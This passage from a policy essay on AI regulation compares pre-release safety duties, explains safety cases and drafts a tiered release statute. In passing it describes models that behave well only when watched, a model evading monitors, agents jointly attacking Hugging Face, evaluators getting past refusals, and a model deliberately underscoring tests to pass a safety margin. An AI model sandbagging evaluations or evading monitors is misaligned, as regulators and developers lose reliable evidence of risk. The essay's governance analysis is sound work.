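| EU AI Act and Code | 10^25 FLOP, or designation | Developer before release, Commission afterwards | Developer's own criteria | Required, but of no fixed size | Release | Updated reports | Fines, restriction or withdrawal |
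| California's SB 53 | Frontier developer with over $500 million in revenue | State, to show a breach | Developer's own framework | Not required | Release | Developer publishes changes within 30 days | Up to $1 million per violation |
| Gottheimer–Lawler bill | Release or substantial modification of a covered model | Developer gives access; NSA makes recommendations | NSA's judgement | None reported | Release after 30 or 60 days | After a substantial modification | None reported |

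In every row, somebody has to act before anyone has proved harm. The regimes differ most over who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. A fishing fleet has to catch fewer fish when the stock survey is poor, and a company that does not know what its waste contains may not dump it. But a chemical with a doubtful file stays on sale, and so does an AI model whose developer has itself judged the model's risks acceptable.

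Only ICES ties the size of the safety margin to the measured error, so the fleet gains from a better survey. A developer under the EU's Code of Practice, by contrast, may gain from not improving its test.

Whether someone can proceed without a decision from the authority affects when outside checks happen. Officials examine applications first when approval is required, as with dumping and most genetically modified crops. If a product can go ahead without a decision, an outside check of its adequacy often comes late or not at all. ECHA, for instance, first checks only whether a chemical file is complete. A drafter who allows developers to proceed without a decision therefore has to require an earlier outside check, while one who requires approval has to give the authority a reason to decide.

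### Affirmative safety

*Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) proposes placing the whole burden of proof on the developer. A regulator would list the main large-scale risks and set a maximum acceptable probability for each. The developer would have to present evidence that its activities keep every risk below its maximum. If the evidence were inconclusive, the developer would not have met the duty.

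Wasil and colleagues illustrate their approach with limits of 1 in 100,000 for biological weapons, cyber-attacks and loss of control, 1 in 10,000 for misinformation and 1 in 1,000 for an economic shock. A legislature would also have to specify what each limit covers, such as a single model or all the new models in a year. If 40 new models a year each had a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a biological catastrophe, the combined risk would be about 1 in 2,500 a year. If the limit applied to all 40 together, each could have a risk of only 1 in 4 million.

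The developer could support its argument with evidence about the model's outputs, internal workings and training, and about the company's security and emergency planning. Evidence about internal workings matters most for models that can tell when they are being tested. Wasil and colleagues suggest testing the developer's tools for studying these workings on two models that behave identically for different reasons. One follows instructions, and the other follows them only when it infers that it is being watched. The tools pass if they can distinguish the two models. In 2024, research on internal workings had not yet produced findings that could meaningfully strengthen such an argument.

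### How a safety case works

A developer could set out this evidence in a safety case. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) would require the case to show that the probability of a catastrophe during a stated period of use is below an acceptable threshold, for example 0.1%. That is a hundred times the 1 in 100,000 in *Affirmative safety*, although Joshua Clymer and David Krueger worked on both papers. Both numbers are only examples, and this literature contains no agreed limit that a regulator could adopt.

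Their method has six steps. Suppose a company wants its staff to use a new model for writing software:

1. It describes the whole system, including the monitors and human reviewers, and where the system will run.
2. It replaces the vague claim that nothing terrible will happen with specific outcomes to avoid, such as the model's weights leaving the company's servers.
3. It justifies its assumptions about the setting, for instance that outsiders cannot steal the weights.
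4. It divides the system into smaller parts, such as one agent and the classifier that monitors it.
5. It argues that no part is likely to cause any of the listed outcomes alone.
6. It makes the same argument for the parts acting together.

The last step would have mattered at OpenAI in July 2026, when hundreds of agents that the company had meant to keep apart attacked Hugging Face together. A case that covered only single agents would have missed that danger.

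Clymer and colleagues describe four kinds of argument that a developer can use:

- inability: the model could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting
- control: the model could not do so under the existing safeguards
- trustworthiness: the model could do so but reliably behaves as intended
- deference: AI advisers at least as credible as human experts judge the system safe

They expect developers to move down this list as models become more capable. The "cannot rule out" decisions of 2025 and 2026 fit that prediction, because Anthropic and OpenAI moved from arguing that their models lacked dangerous capabilities to relying on safeguards.

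### Whether anyone can write a sound case

The main objection to requiring safety cases is that nobody yet knows how to write a sound one for the most capable models. An inability argument requires testers who are about as good as future users at finding dangerous ways to use a model. A control argument requires monitors that the model cannot evade, and GPT-6 Astra sometimes evaded OpenAI's monitors when testers told it to. A trustworthiness argument has to cover rare inputs that no tester tried, as well as models that behave well only until they see an opportunity to misbehave. A deference argument doesn't solve the problem, because someone first has to show that the AI advisers are trustworthy.

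Clymer and colleagues largely concede the point. They rated sixteen example arguments on how soon developers could use them, how much confidence they could give and how well they would work for very powerful models. No argument received full marks on all three, and Clymer and colleagues expect that strong arguments for such models will need advances in research. Two years later, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) still called the debate about safety cases for frontier AI "nascent" in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*.

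OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) takes an intermediate position, arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". The company is building towards such cases but acknowledges that making them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power is challenging, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

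*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, 卜's article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes the procedure. A member of another team looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissent report, and the training team has to reply. Senior leaders then review the case, and any of them can veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert in time, the affected run pauses automatically, whereas silence under the Gottheimer–Lawler bill would allow release.

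The guidelines cover only training, not internal or external deployment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported in November that the company had introduced safety cases and now required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and from internal use to release. The company acknowledged that the new requirements slowed releases. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi was unsure that the September guidelines would be enough but thought that full implementation would put OpenAI "miles ahead" of current practice. However, the leaders who hold the vetoes all work for OpenAI, and the company can change the procedure at any time.

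The objection is strong against a law that demands a complete safety case for every release, because such a law would either block frontier models or lead companies to write persuasive documents. It is weaker against a law that adjusts the permitted use to the strength of the case. A safety case only has to cover deployment "in a given way" (*Safety cases for frontier AI*, 2024). A developer that cannot show that a model is safe to release to the general public may still be able to show that it is safe to release to 200 vetted security teams for six months.

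### Broad principles or specific rules

A duty could state a principle, such as that frontier models must be safe and secure, or a rule that prescribes a particular test. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) explains that rules give developers more certainty and are easier to enforce than principles, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better when regulators do not know exactly which behaviour they want.

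Schuett and colleagues recommend starting mostly with principles, closely overseeing how developers comply, and urgently building up regulators' expertise. They expect the regime to become more rule-based over time. They list seven assumptions behind this advice and accept that more rules might be better if those assumptions are wrong.

Several of the assumptions have held up. Developers still invent most of the safety practices, their incentives still differ from the public interest, and the risks are still changing quickly. The most doubtful is that regulators are better at judging whether a company's practices are adequate than at writing detailed rules. ECHA has taken years to find inadequate chemical files, even though it can compare them with standard tests. The European Commission would struggle to reject a developer's loose capability tier because no rule sets a better one. Schuett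 and colleagues also assume that regulators have limited expertise and information, which makes the close oversight they recommend harder to provide.

They note that the right level of detail can differ from one requirement to another. A statute should therefore leave developers and evaluators room to choose and improve the tests, because any test it specified could be obsolete within months. But a legislature can fix dates, the default on silence, the choice of evaluator and the consequences of each result by rule, because these do not depend on the state of the science. Leaving them vague would mostly help a developer that wanted to avoid the duty.

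### Triggers by company or by model

Proposals usually apply a duty to models above a compute or capability threshold. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes applying it to companies instead. Its sample clause covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one.

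They argue that training compute is becoming harder to define and less informative. OpenAI's o1-mini, released in 2024, outperformed many larger models at mathematics and coding but almost certainly fell below California's proposed threshold. Models like it also improve when they use more computing power to answer a question, which a training threshold does not count. A statute would have to specify whether to count failed training runs, the computation used to create training data, and learning that continues after release. A developer near the threshold would have reason to interpret each of these points in its own favour.

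A capability trigger has a worse problem, which is that it gives developers a reason not to look for dangerous capabilities, since finding one would make the law apply. Much of what the public knows about these dangers comes from developers' tests, so less testing could seriously reduce that knowledge.

Some risks also come from a company as a whole rather than from any one of its models. A thief might steal a powerful training method, an employee might sabotage the monitoring software, or dozens of small models might do together what none could do alone. Duties that apply to a single large model would not cover these risks.

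A spending trigger also has gaps. A company spending $900 million a year would escape it, even if it had built the world's most dangerous model. The sample clause also requires someone to decide which research aims at abilities comparable to human thought, and that is no easier than counting operations. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that the spending threshold may need changing, but expect it to need fewer changes than a compute threshold.

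Anthropic's June 2026 framework combines the approaches by covering only large companies that train large models. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* gives the compute threshold as 10^25 FLOP and reports that Anthropic proposes reviewing the criteria at least once a year and eventually basing them on capabilities instead of compute. Requiring both a large company and a large model exempts small firms, but it also exempts a large company's model if it is efficient enough to fall below the compute threshold.

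OpenAI likewise wants the rules to cover only "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" at the frontier, with obligations proportionate to capability (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). A duty could combine the two kinds of trigger by using company spending to determine who must test and test results to determine what happens next. A large developer would then have to test regardless of what it expects to find, which removes most of the reason not to look. A power to designate other models, like the one in the EU's AI Act, would cover dangerous models from smaller companies.

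### What deadlines do to decisions

A deadline protects developers from an authority that never answers, but it may also make the authority less careful. In a 2008 study of American drug reviews, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn linked approvals just before a deadline to later safety problems. Haste may not have caused those problems, since difficult applications may both take longer and involve riskier drugs. But the link is a reason not to judge an AI regulator only by how often it meets its deadlines.

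The danger is greatest when an official who is still unsure at the deadline must either approve the model or refuse it outright. An intermediate outcome would let the official make a defensible decision without pretending to be certain.

Unlike a deadline, a minimum waiting period guarantees time for testing. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes principles for AI legislation. They include a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before developers use a powerful new model to build more advanced successors, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). If the wait applied to every generation, a developer could complete at most about four generations a year with a 90-day wait, or six with a 60-day wait. The wait would not ensure that anyone uses the time for testing, so a review would still need a final date and an outcome.

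### A draft duty

The following draft would apply to the models of any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research, and to any other model the authority designates. The numbers illustrate how the clauses fit together, and a legislature would have to justify the numbers it chose.

1. *Bands.* The developer must test each new frontier model before its staff use it widely, and again before release. For each listed harm, the authority publishes a lower and an upper level. A result below the lower level permits ordinary release, and a result between the levels permits limited release. A result at or above the upper level blocks both wide internal use and release, unless the developer proves in a safety case that its safeguards are sufficient for the proposed use.
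2. *Margin.* Before comparing a score with the levels, the developer multiplies it by exp(3.09 × σ), where σ is the measured error of the test. The developer may not use a σ below 0.1.
3. *Decision.* The authority decides within 45 days and publishes its reasons. It may take another 30 days if it names the evidence it still needs. If it misses the final date, an independent panel must decide within 15 days. In the meantime the developer may begin a limited release, unless the result is at or above the upper level.
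4. *Limited release.* The developer gives access only to vetted users, monitors what they do, keeps the weights on secure servers and remains able to withdraw the model. The decision names the evidence that would widen or end the release.
5. *Independent checking.* The authority chooses an outside evaluator and pays it from a levy on developers. The evaluator repeats some of the tests, judges whether the evidence is adequate and writes the best case against release. If required evidence is missing, access stops until the developer supplies it.
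6. *Expiry.* Permission ends after twelve months unless the authority renews it on the basis of new tests.

The two levels in the first clause work like those of the London Protocol's Action List. The middle band also resembles what the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) calls an if-then commitment, which requires certain safeguards if a model has a certain capability. The burden of proof increases with each band, and the developer has to write a full safety case only in the top one.

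The number 3.09 replaces the 1.645 that ICES uses. If test errors follow the assumed distribution, this lowers the chance that the true score is above the adjusted one from 1 in 20 to about 1 in 1,000. The number is stricter to account for harms that are harder to reverse than the depletion of a fish stock.

### One model with different results

Suppose a covered developer submits a model called Cedar on 1 March 2027. On the authority's scale for cyber-attacks, the lower level is 40 and the upper level is 70.

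| Cedar's score | σ | Adjusted score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.1 | 34 | Ordinary release |
| 25 | 0.2 | 46 | Limited release |
| 40 | 0.1 | 54 | Limited release |
| 60 | 0.1 | 82 | No release without a safety case |

If Cedar scores 25 on a precise test, and the evaluator repeats some of the runs and finds nothing to change, the authority approves ordinary release on 15 April. The permission lasts until 15 April 2028. With a less precise test, the same score would allow only a limited release. The developer could then pay for more test runs to reduce the error.

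If Cedar scores 40, the developer may offer it to 300 vetted security teams. The decision might allow a wider release after six months if the monitors have found no serious misuse and a second set of tests gives a lower adjusted score. If the authority has not decided by 15 May, even with its extension, the limited release can start while the panel works until 30 May. A slow authority therefore delays full release without preventing it, and the public keeps some protection.

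If Cedar scores 60, the adjusted score of 82 blocks its release even though the raw score is below 70. The developer proposes a public version that refuses to help with attacks. The evaluator gets past the refusals in 8% of attempts, and the developer cannot show that its other monitors would catch those attempts. The evidence is inconclusive, so the developer loses and Cedar stays in a sealed research environment. The developer could return with a narrower case for release, such as to ten government defence teams working on isolated networks for three months.

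### Where the clauses are weakest

The bands depend on levels that someone has to choose without much evidence. If the authority had set its upper level at OpenAI's Critical threshold, GPT-6 Astra would have needed a kind of safety case that OpenAI itself considers aspirational. As more models reached that level, companies would press the government to raise it. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) recommends a significant buffer between the level at which developers must report a capability and the level at which work must pause. That supports having two levels, but the proposal concerns a project run by the American government, where no company would lose sales by reporting a high score.

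The margin covers only random error. *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes reliability, whether a measurement gives consistent results, from validity, whether it measures the right thing. σ measures only reliability. A model that deliberately scored 20 in every run would have a very small σ, so it would get the smallest margin the clause allows. Its adjusted score would be 27, and it would qualify for an ordinary release. The authority could reduce this risk by using the evaluator's score whenever it is higher than the developer's, but that would not help if the model deceived both. The 1 in 1,000 figure would also be too optimistic if the errors had more extreme values than a normal distribution predicts.

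The decision clause could let officials avoid responsibility. An authority that does not want to approve or refuse anything may prefer limited release, which it can get for a while by doing nothing. The panel is supposed to prevent this, but its members would have only 15 days to understand a case that the authority had failed to finish in 75. Publishing the reasons and the number of missed deadlines would at least let legislators see whether the authority needed more staff.

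The safety of limited release depends on how well the developer vets and monitors its customers. Criminals can steal a vetted user's password, and each additional customer makes that more likely. The clause also favours organisations that can afford the vetting process. Large banks might get access to Cedar months before small hospitals, even though attackers target both.

Independent checking depends on having enough evaluators with enough access. California has begun to address the supply of evaluators with two bills, signed by Governor Newsom in September 2026, that establish a framework for independent evaluations and audits, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. Access may be harder to secure. Anthropic and OpenAI promised embedded evaluators access like that of their own employees, but thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier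 Essay*, reports that they have not fully provided it, partly to protect trade secrets. thezvi also doubts that anyone can specify a risk report that a determined company could not game. Amodei argues, in a passage thezvi quotes, that compliance with AI legislation should not shield a company from liability. Such a rule would help because a developer that satisfied a lenient evaluator could still have to pay for harm caused by its own carelessness.

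Expiry works only while the developer controls the model. It would not affect weights published after an ordinary release, so the authority would need to demand stronger evidence before allowing publication. Renewals would also add a lot of work. If developers released 40 models a year and kept each on the market for three years, the authority would eventually face 80 renewals a year as well as 40 new decisions. It would be tempted to renew most of them without much thought, especially once hospitals and businesses depended on the models.
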